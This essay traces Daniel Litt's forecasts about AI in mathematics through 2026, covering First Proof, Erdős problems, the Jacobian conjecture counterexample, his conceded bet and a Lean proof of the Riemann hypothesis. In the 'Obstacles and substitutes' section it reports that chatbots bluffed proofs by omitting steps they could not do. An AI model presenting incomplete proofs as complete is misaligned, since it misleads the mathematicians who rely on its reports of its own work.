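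He thought it very likely that within 15 or 20 years automated systems would have advantages over people in many areas of mathematics. If AI progress stopped, however, he expected existing models to make mathematicians only a percent or two more productive and to make searching for examples easier. He compared this to the arrival of Google. Older colleagues had told him that Google made them more productive, but he could not think of a good way to see the gain in the record.

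### The Riemann hypothesis and the other Millennium problems

Litt gave about a 15% chance that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis within ten years. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a known estimate by much more than √x. Litt thought it more approachable than the Hodge conjecture because mathematicians had some idea of what a proof should look like.

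The idea comes from a similar statement about curves over finite fields, which André Weil proved in the 1940s. For a curve over a field with q elements, the number of points differs from q + 1 by at most 2g√q, where g is a whole number that measures how complicated the curve is. In the FrontierMath problem about x³y + y³z + z³x = 0, for example, g is 3 and q is 5¹⁸, so the count can differ from q + 1 by at most 6 × 5⁹, and it differs by exactly that much. Some steps in Weil's proofs make no sense when one replaces the curve with the ordinary whole numbers. Litt thought one of the attempts to make them work might succeed, but mathematicians had been hoping for this since Weil's time.

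Progress in AI had hardly changed his estimate. He did not think the tasks AI could help with, then or soon, were the ones holding up the major conjectures. He predicted that AI would solve none of the Millennium problems autonomously within ten years, and that people and machines together would solve one at most.

The second part of that prediction failed within a year. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis by adapting a different proof for curves, by Sergei Stepanov. A forecaster who gives an event a 15% chance is not badly wrong if it happens, but 15% spread evenly over ten years is only about 1.5% for the first year. The prediction about autonomous solutions is harder to score. In the letter that Mowshowitz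 (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right setting before Claude outpaced him. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, mention a heated dispute over how much people contributed to the Navier–Stokes solution.

### Mildly interesting conjectures

Litt's most cautious-sounding forecast was about much smaller problems. In August 2025 he had remarked that, given what the models could do, it was strange that they had not resolved many mildly interesting conjectures, meaning questions that someone cared enough about to state in print and had probably spent at least a few hours on. In the interview he said AI would quite likely resolve a lot of them autonomously within the next year.

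He was inconsistent about whether this had already begun. Early in the conversation he said some recent results arguably qualified and his prediction had perhaps come true. Later he said AI had not started to resolve interesting open questions, and took this as mild evidence that mathematics contains few easy ones. Near the end he said such results were now "arguably" starting to appear. The difference between "interesting" and "mildly interesting" may explain some of the inconsistency. It is also hard to tell how much anyone had tried to solve these problems before. The 1996 paper behind Problem 124 had 14 citations, which Litt considered few for its age, and many of those probably cited it for something else.

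He rated the open problems that AI had solved so far at about the level of an easy or middling Olympiad problem. He also expected existing systems to solve some mildly interesting conjectures if they could make a million attempts at each. This ability is weaker than it sounds, because someone still has to find the correct proof among the failures. By September 2026 the forecast looked far too modest, and Litt wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) that AI systems were autonomously resolving major open questions.

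At the end of 2025, though, it was hard to judge the models from their successes, because companies could announce the problems their systems had solved and leave out the rest. Litt remembered one OpenAI paper that included the failures. He recalled that the researchers took about ten open problems from a conference's proceedings and the model solved one.

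## The First Proof test and his revised view of February 2026

Litt opened his essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, published on 20 February 2026, by saying that he now expected to lose the bet. At the end of 2025 he had still put the chance of losing at about 25%. His estimate had therefore at least doubled in a couple of months, since expecting to lose means a chance above 50%.

The essay is the clearest account of his shift because he admits in it that he had misjudged what existing models could already do. He thought this mistake had shown more in the mood of his comments than in their content. He wrote that he had been revising his timelines slowly for a year and that the facts had not changed much since his earlier posts. Marginal Revolution introduced him as someone generally seen as a skeptic, which gives the admission more weight.

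The essay also compares one of his numerical forecasts with a result from First Proof, a test that had ended the week before.

### Ten lemmas in a week

In early February eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished work. One of them, Martin Hairer, has won the Fields Medal, which is among the highest prizes in mathematics. They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs encrypted for about a week so that anyone could try the questions on an AI system. They asked for proofs, so a guessed answer did not count.

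One question, from the computer scientist Daniel Spielman, concerns networks of points joined by links. Each point is given a number, and each link adds the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends to a total. A group of points is ε-light if the links inside it never contribute more than a fraction ε of the total, whatever the numbers are. In a network of 100 points with every pair linked, the largest 0.1-light group has ten points. Spielman asked whether there is a fixed positive number c such that every network of n points has an ε-light group of at least c × ε × n points. The answer is yes. A coin toss would give the right answer half the time, so the difficulty lies in proving it for every network.

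First Proof was similar to a test Litt had run in April 2025, when he asked o3 to prove lemmas from an unfinished paper and every proof was fatally flawed. It was larger than Litt's test and covered more fields. The organizers also fixed the list of questions before anyone knew which ones AI could answer, so a company could not quietly drop the ones its system failed.

Litt had weakly expected AI to solve two or three of the ten problems, and thought four or five plausible. He counted six to eight correct solutions across all the attempts.

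Counting across all attempts is generous. OpenAI ultimately stood behind five proofs from an unreleased model, and Google DeepMind credited its system Aletheia with six. Three problems were on both lists, so the two companies had eight between them. OpenAI's staff had also suggested approaches for their model to pursue. Some of the lemmas had close precedents in the literature, so a model may have found part of the argument there. The correct proofs were mixed with a great many wrong ones, including one that OpenAI had at first thought was probably right.

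Aletheia worked autonomously, though, and its six solutions are more than the five Litt had thought plausible. He had therefore guessed too low, even without counting OpenAI's submissions.

The writer Peli Grietzer argued in Litt's defence that the forecast of two or three fitted the publicly available models quite well. If so, Litt had misjudged only the systems he couldn't test. That is a fair excuse for someone who judges models by using them, but it doesn't help much with the bet, which is about the best AI models of 2030, including companies' private ones. Litt was less forgiving in the essay, where he wrote that he had been poorly calibrated about existing models.

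### Eight hours with GPT-5 Pro

Litt had once spent eight hours trying to get a counterexample out of GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest public model, without giving it any hints. This was an inefficient use of his time, and it had seemed to be evidence that the models were far from doing research on their own. In February 2026, he instead saw the eight hours as the time needed to automate the search, not as evidence that the model had reached a barrier.

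In such a session, a person mostly points out that an attempt has failed and asks for another. A scaffold can do that for hours. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts succeeds is about 95%. So a model that only generalizes shallowly, by applying a known technique slightly beyond where others have used it, might still solve hard problems if it makes enough attempts.

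The calculation assumes that the attempts differ, since repetition doesn't help if a model makes the same mistake every time. It also assumes that something can pick out the correct attempt from the 299 others. Counterexamples are usually easy to check but long proofs in English are not, which is why scaffolds with a good checker, and proofs in Lean, matter so much to this argument.

In his Epoch AI interview, Litt had already made this point about mildly interesting conjectures. In February he applied it to work good enough for the best journals.

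Later in the year, several people got results in roughly this way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) describes how Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, asked ChatGPT in July to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about network flows. He prodded it after each failure until it produced a counterexample, which he checked. An Anthropic employee used prompts like "keep going" to get Claude to produce a new finding related to the Riemann hypothesis.

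### Obstacles and substitutes

Repetition helps with some of the obstacles Litt had listed in 2025 much more than with others. Bluffing, for instance, does less harm when a checker reviews the model's proofs before a reader sees them. Aletheia offered no proof for the four First Proof problems it did not solve, as Litt had hoped a model would do with the Olympiad problem it couldn't solve. Ordinary chatbots still bluffed. In Science Friday's *Move over, vibe-coding. Vibe-proving is here for math* (2026), broadcast on 27 March, Litt compared their bluffs to those of undergraduates who leave out the step they can't do and hope for full marks. The mathematician Emily Riehl, the other guest, suggested that when an AI proof is beyond human understanding and comes only in English, mathematicians should perhaps throw it away and ask for a formalization.

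It is harder to see how repetition would help with a six-month project in which each stage depends on the one before, or with learning a concept new to the model. Litt eventually answered that a system may not need to do these things the way a person does. He told Be Giant in August that the models had picked up some missing abilities more easily than he expected, and that others had turned out to be unnecessary. The models still lacked many human skills, he said, but they were so far beyond people in other respects, such as knowledge, that they could use those strengths to compensate for the skills they lacked.

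This partly reverses his old argument about knowledge. In 2025 he discounted the models' scores because their enormous knowledge let them look up what a person would have to work out. He told Be Giant that a person who knew that much would almost certainly be doing very good mathematics, and that since the models weren't, something had to be missing. That inference was reasonable, but he wrongly assumed that whatever was missing would be hard to supply.

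On creativity, Litt asked in the February essay whether a language model could invent schemes or perfectoid spaces, two concepts that reshaped algebraic geometry. He then asked whether he or the reader could, and granted that this is a high standard that a useful tool need not meet. He also asked whether a model could do something less demanding, like come up with a new technique, make an interesting definition, or ask the right question. He doubted that any part of research was closed to models in principle. But much of mathematics consists of finding analogies and ways of thinking that nobody can check line by line, and he thought models' ability to do this was still unclear.

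Theory-building remained his main reservation for the rest of the year. He told Science Friday that the most influential mathematics is closer to philosophy than to science, because it gives other mathematicians a way of understanding a new kind of object. In September, *The Mathematician's Guide to AI* (Li and Litt, 2026) again named theory-building and finding the right questions as weaknesses of AI models.

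The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman doesn't think the reservation will last. When he won a Fields Medal in July 2026, he announced that he was joining OpenAI. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he recalls people saying that AI might speak but would never do mathematics, and then that it might win contests but would never do research. Those failed predictions are a good reason to distrust similar ones, but they aren't evidence that models can build theories. Greg Burnham, who had interviewed Litt for Epoch AI, told the same reporter that the evidence so far fits either outcome.

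### The unit distance problem

Litt also told Science Friday that AI was definitely not revolutionizing mathematics yet. He knew of about three Erdős problems that AI had solved entirely on its own, and another six or seven that people had solved with its help. He hoped the tools would soon be useful on more interesting questions, ones that people had seriously tried to answer.

Less than two months later, in May, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The problem is to place n points in the plane so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs. A grid with spacing 1/5 gives about 6n, because 5² = 3² + 4² and so a point well inside the grid has twelve others at distance exactly 1 (four along the axes and eight at slanted positions). Finer grids can do better still, but the gain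 grows extremely slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than this, meaning that for any fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for some fixed δ.

The solution used a technique from algebraic number theory, which the Inquirer describes as well known but tricky. Litt was one of nine mathematicians who checked the argument and signed a companion paper about it. Li and Litt call the solution autonomous. Tsimerman said he would have accepted it into any journal "without hesitation".

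At the end of 2025, Litt forecast that AI would autonomously resolve many mildly interesting conjectures within a year. That forecast was far too modest, since Noga Alon, another of the nine, called the problem the model solved arguably the best known in discrete geometry. The model's method fits the February essay much better, because it applied an existing technique in an area where few people had thought to use it.

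### A counterexample anyone can check

On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In his post, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, he thanks the mathematician Akhil Mathew for asking about the problem, so a person had chosen it.

The conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials. If a polynomial in one variable has a constant, nonzero slope, its graph is a straight line, so no two inputs give the same output. For several variables, the Jacobian determinant replaces the slope and measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. The conjecture states that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse, and therefore never sends two points to the same place.

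Fable's map sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends both (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) to (0, 2, 0). A reader can check those two values in a couple of minutes, though working out the determinant takes a page of algebra. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’ as AI*, reports that others had verified the result by the next morning.

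Litt explained soon afterwards why everyone had missed such a simple example. According to Bain Capital Ventures' *'Begin Proof' with Daniel Litt*, a summary of his interview with one of the firm's partners, he said that mathematicians had believed the conjecture mostly because nobody had found a counterexample, though few had looked systematically. Researchers tend to pursue whatever seems promising, and he expected that the models do much the same but persist through far more dead ends. Existing ideas might therefore be enough to resolve other well-known conjectures.

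He excluded the Riemann hypothesis and the Hodge conjecture. He thought they needed new ideas rather than more attention, and he had seen no sign that current models could produce such ideas.

### Conceding the bet

On 1 August OpenAI released ten more results, from an internal version of its next model, Astra. They included the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no sequence of finite ones can approximate. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Litt's verdict, "It's a big deal." Within about a week Litt conceded the bet, three and a half years early.

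Litt said the terms of the bet had not yet been met. They required number theory papers of *Annals* quality, and *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from OpenAI, does not list number theory among the fields of its ten results. The cost limit no longer looked like an obstacle. The bet allowed $100,000 per paper, and OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices of an existing model, or $200 each. That estimate leaves out failures, and Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. But at $200 an attempt, OpenAI could have failed about 500 times for every success and still been within the limit.

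Alpöge then gave the ten problems to Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and it solved five within a day. Fable also proved that non-sofic groups exist for people using the ordinary chat interface. So the gap between private and public models, which had partly excused Litt's February forecast, was narrower than the announcement suggested. However, Alpöge had a large advantage because he already knew which problems a model could solve.

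Litt told Be Giant that he had been wrong about both the speed of progress and the form it would take. He had expected the models to do mathematics in a somewhat more human way, so that a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He was sorry about the money but thought losing was probably better for science.

Litt's worries had meanwhile shifted from what AI could do to how mathematicians would respond. He had been hopeful about their response in the February essay, where he imagined a library that holds a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides to explain them. He argued that a mathematician would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions until they understood the answers. In early August, at a meeting OpenAI hosted for about 40 people, he gave a talk titled "The End of Mathematics". The worst case he described was a world in which AI produces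 so much advanced research that there is little incentive to keep human mathematicians. In an online exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, Litt described a related nightmare, in which mathematics departments use AI like a slot machine for theorems and fail to train the next generation, until nobody cares enough to carry on. He considers neither outcome likely.

The hopeful version depends on AI systems explaining mathematics well. In March Litt had asked why a system able to prove an awesome theorem would not also be able to explain it well. Melanie Matchett Wood, who worked with him on the unit distance paper, told the Inquirer in August that the best models were still poor at this, explaining the easy parts at length and hurrying through the hard ones.

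### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof in Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. It ran to 17 million lines, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and a group of independent mathematicians had confirmed it with several proof checkers by the next day.

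Sixteen months earlier, in the post that Willison (2025) preserved, Litt had written that such a proof was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. That was defensible after an Olympiad. His statement about missing ideas, only about four months old, has held up worse, since either a model helped to produce the new ideas or the problem needed fewer of them than he thought. Professional forecasts would not have helped him much. Mowshowitz notes that Metaculus, a forecasting site, still placed the proof in the 2040s as late as July, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the site's forecast one week before the announcement as 2035.

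Alpöge's letter supports a mixture of the two explanations. Alpöge himself came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, one of them new and surprising. He singles out Claude's proposal to chain together √X copies of a tool called a theta lift to study the primes up to X. For primes up to a million, that means a thousand copies in a row. His timeline runs from a related OpenAI announcement on 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks. Litt had expected research of this quality to take months or years.

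In 2025 Litt had told traders that an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably win Besiroglu the bet. Alpöge chose the direction for this proof, so it was not autonomous and would not clearly have met even that condition.
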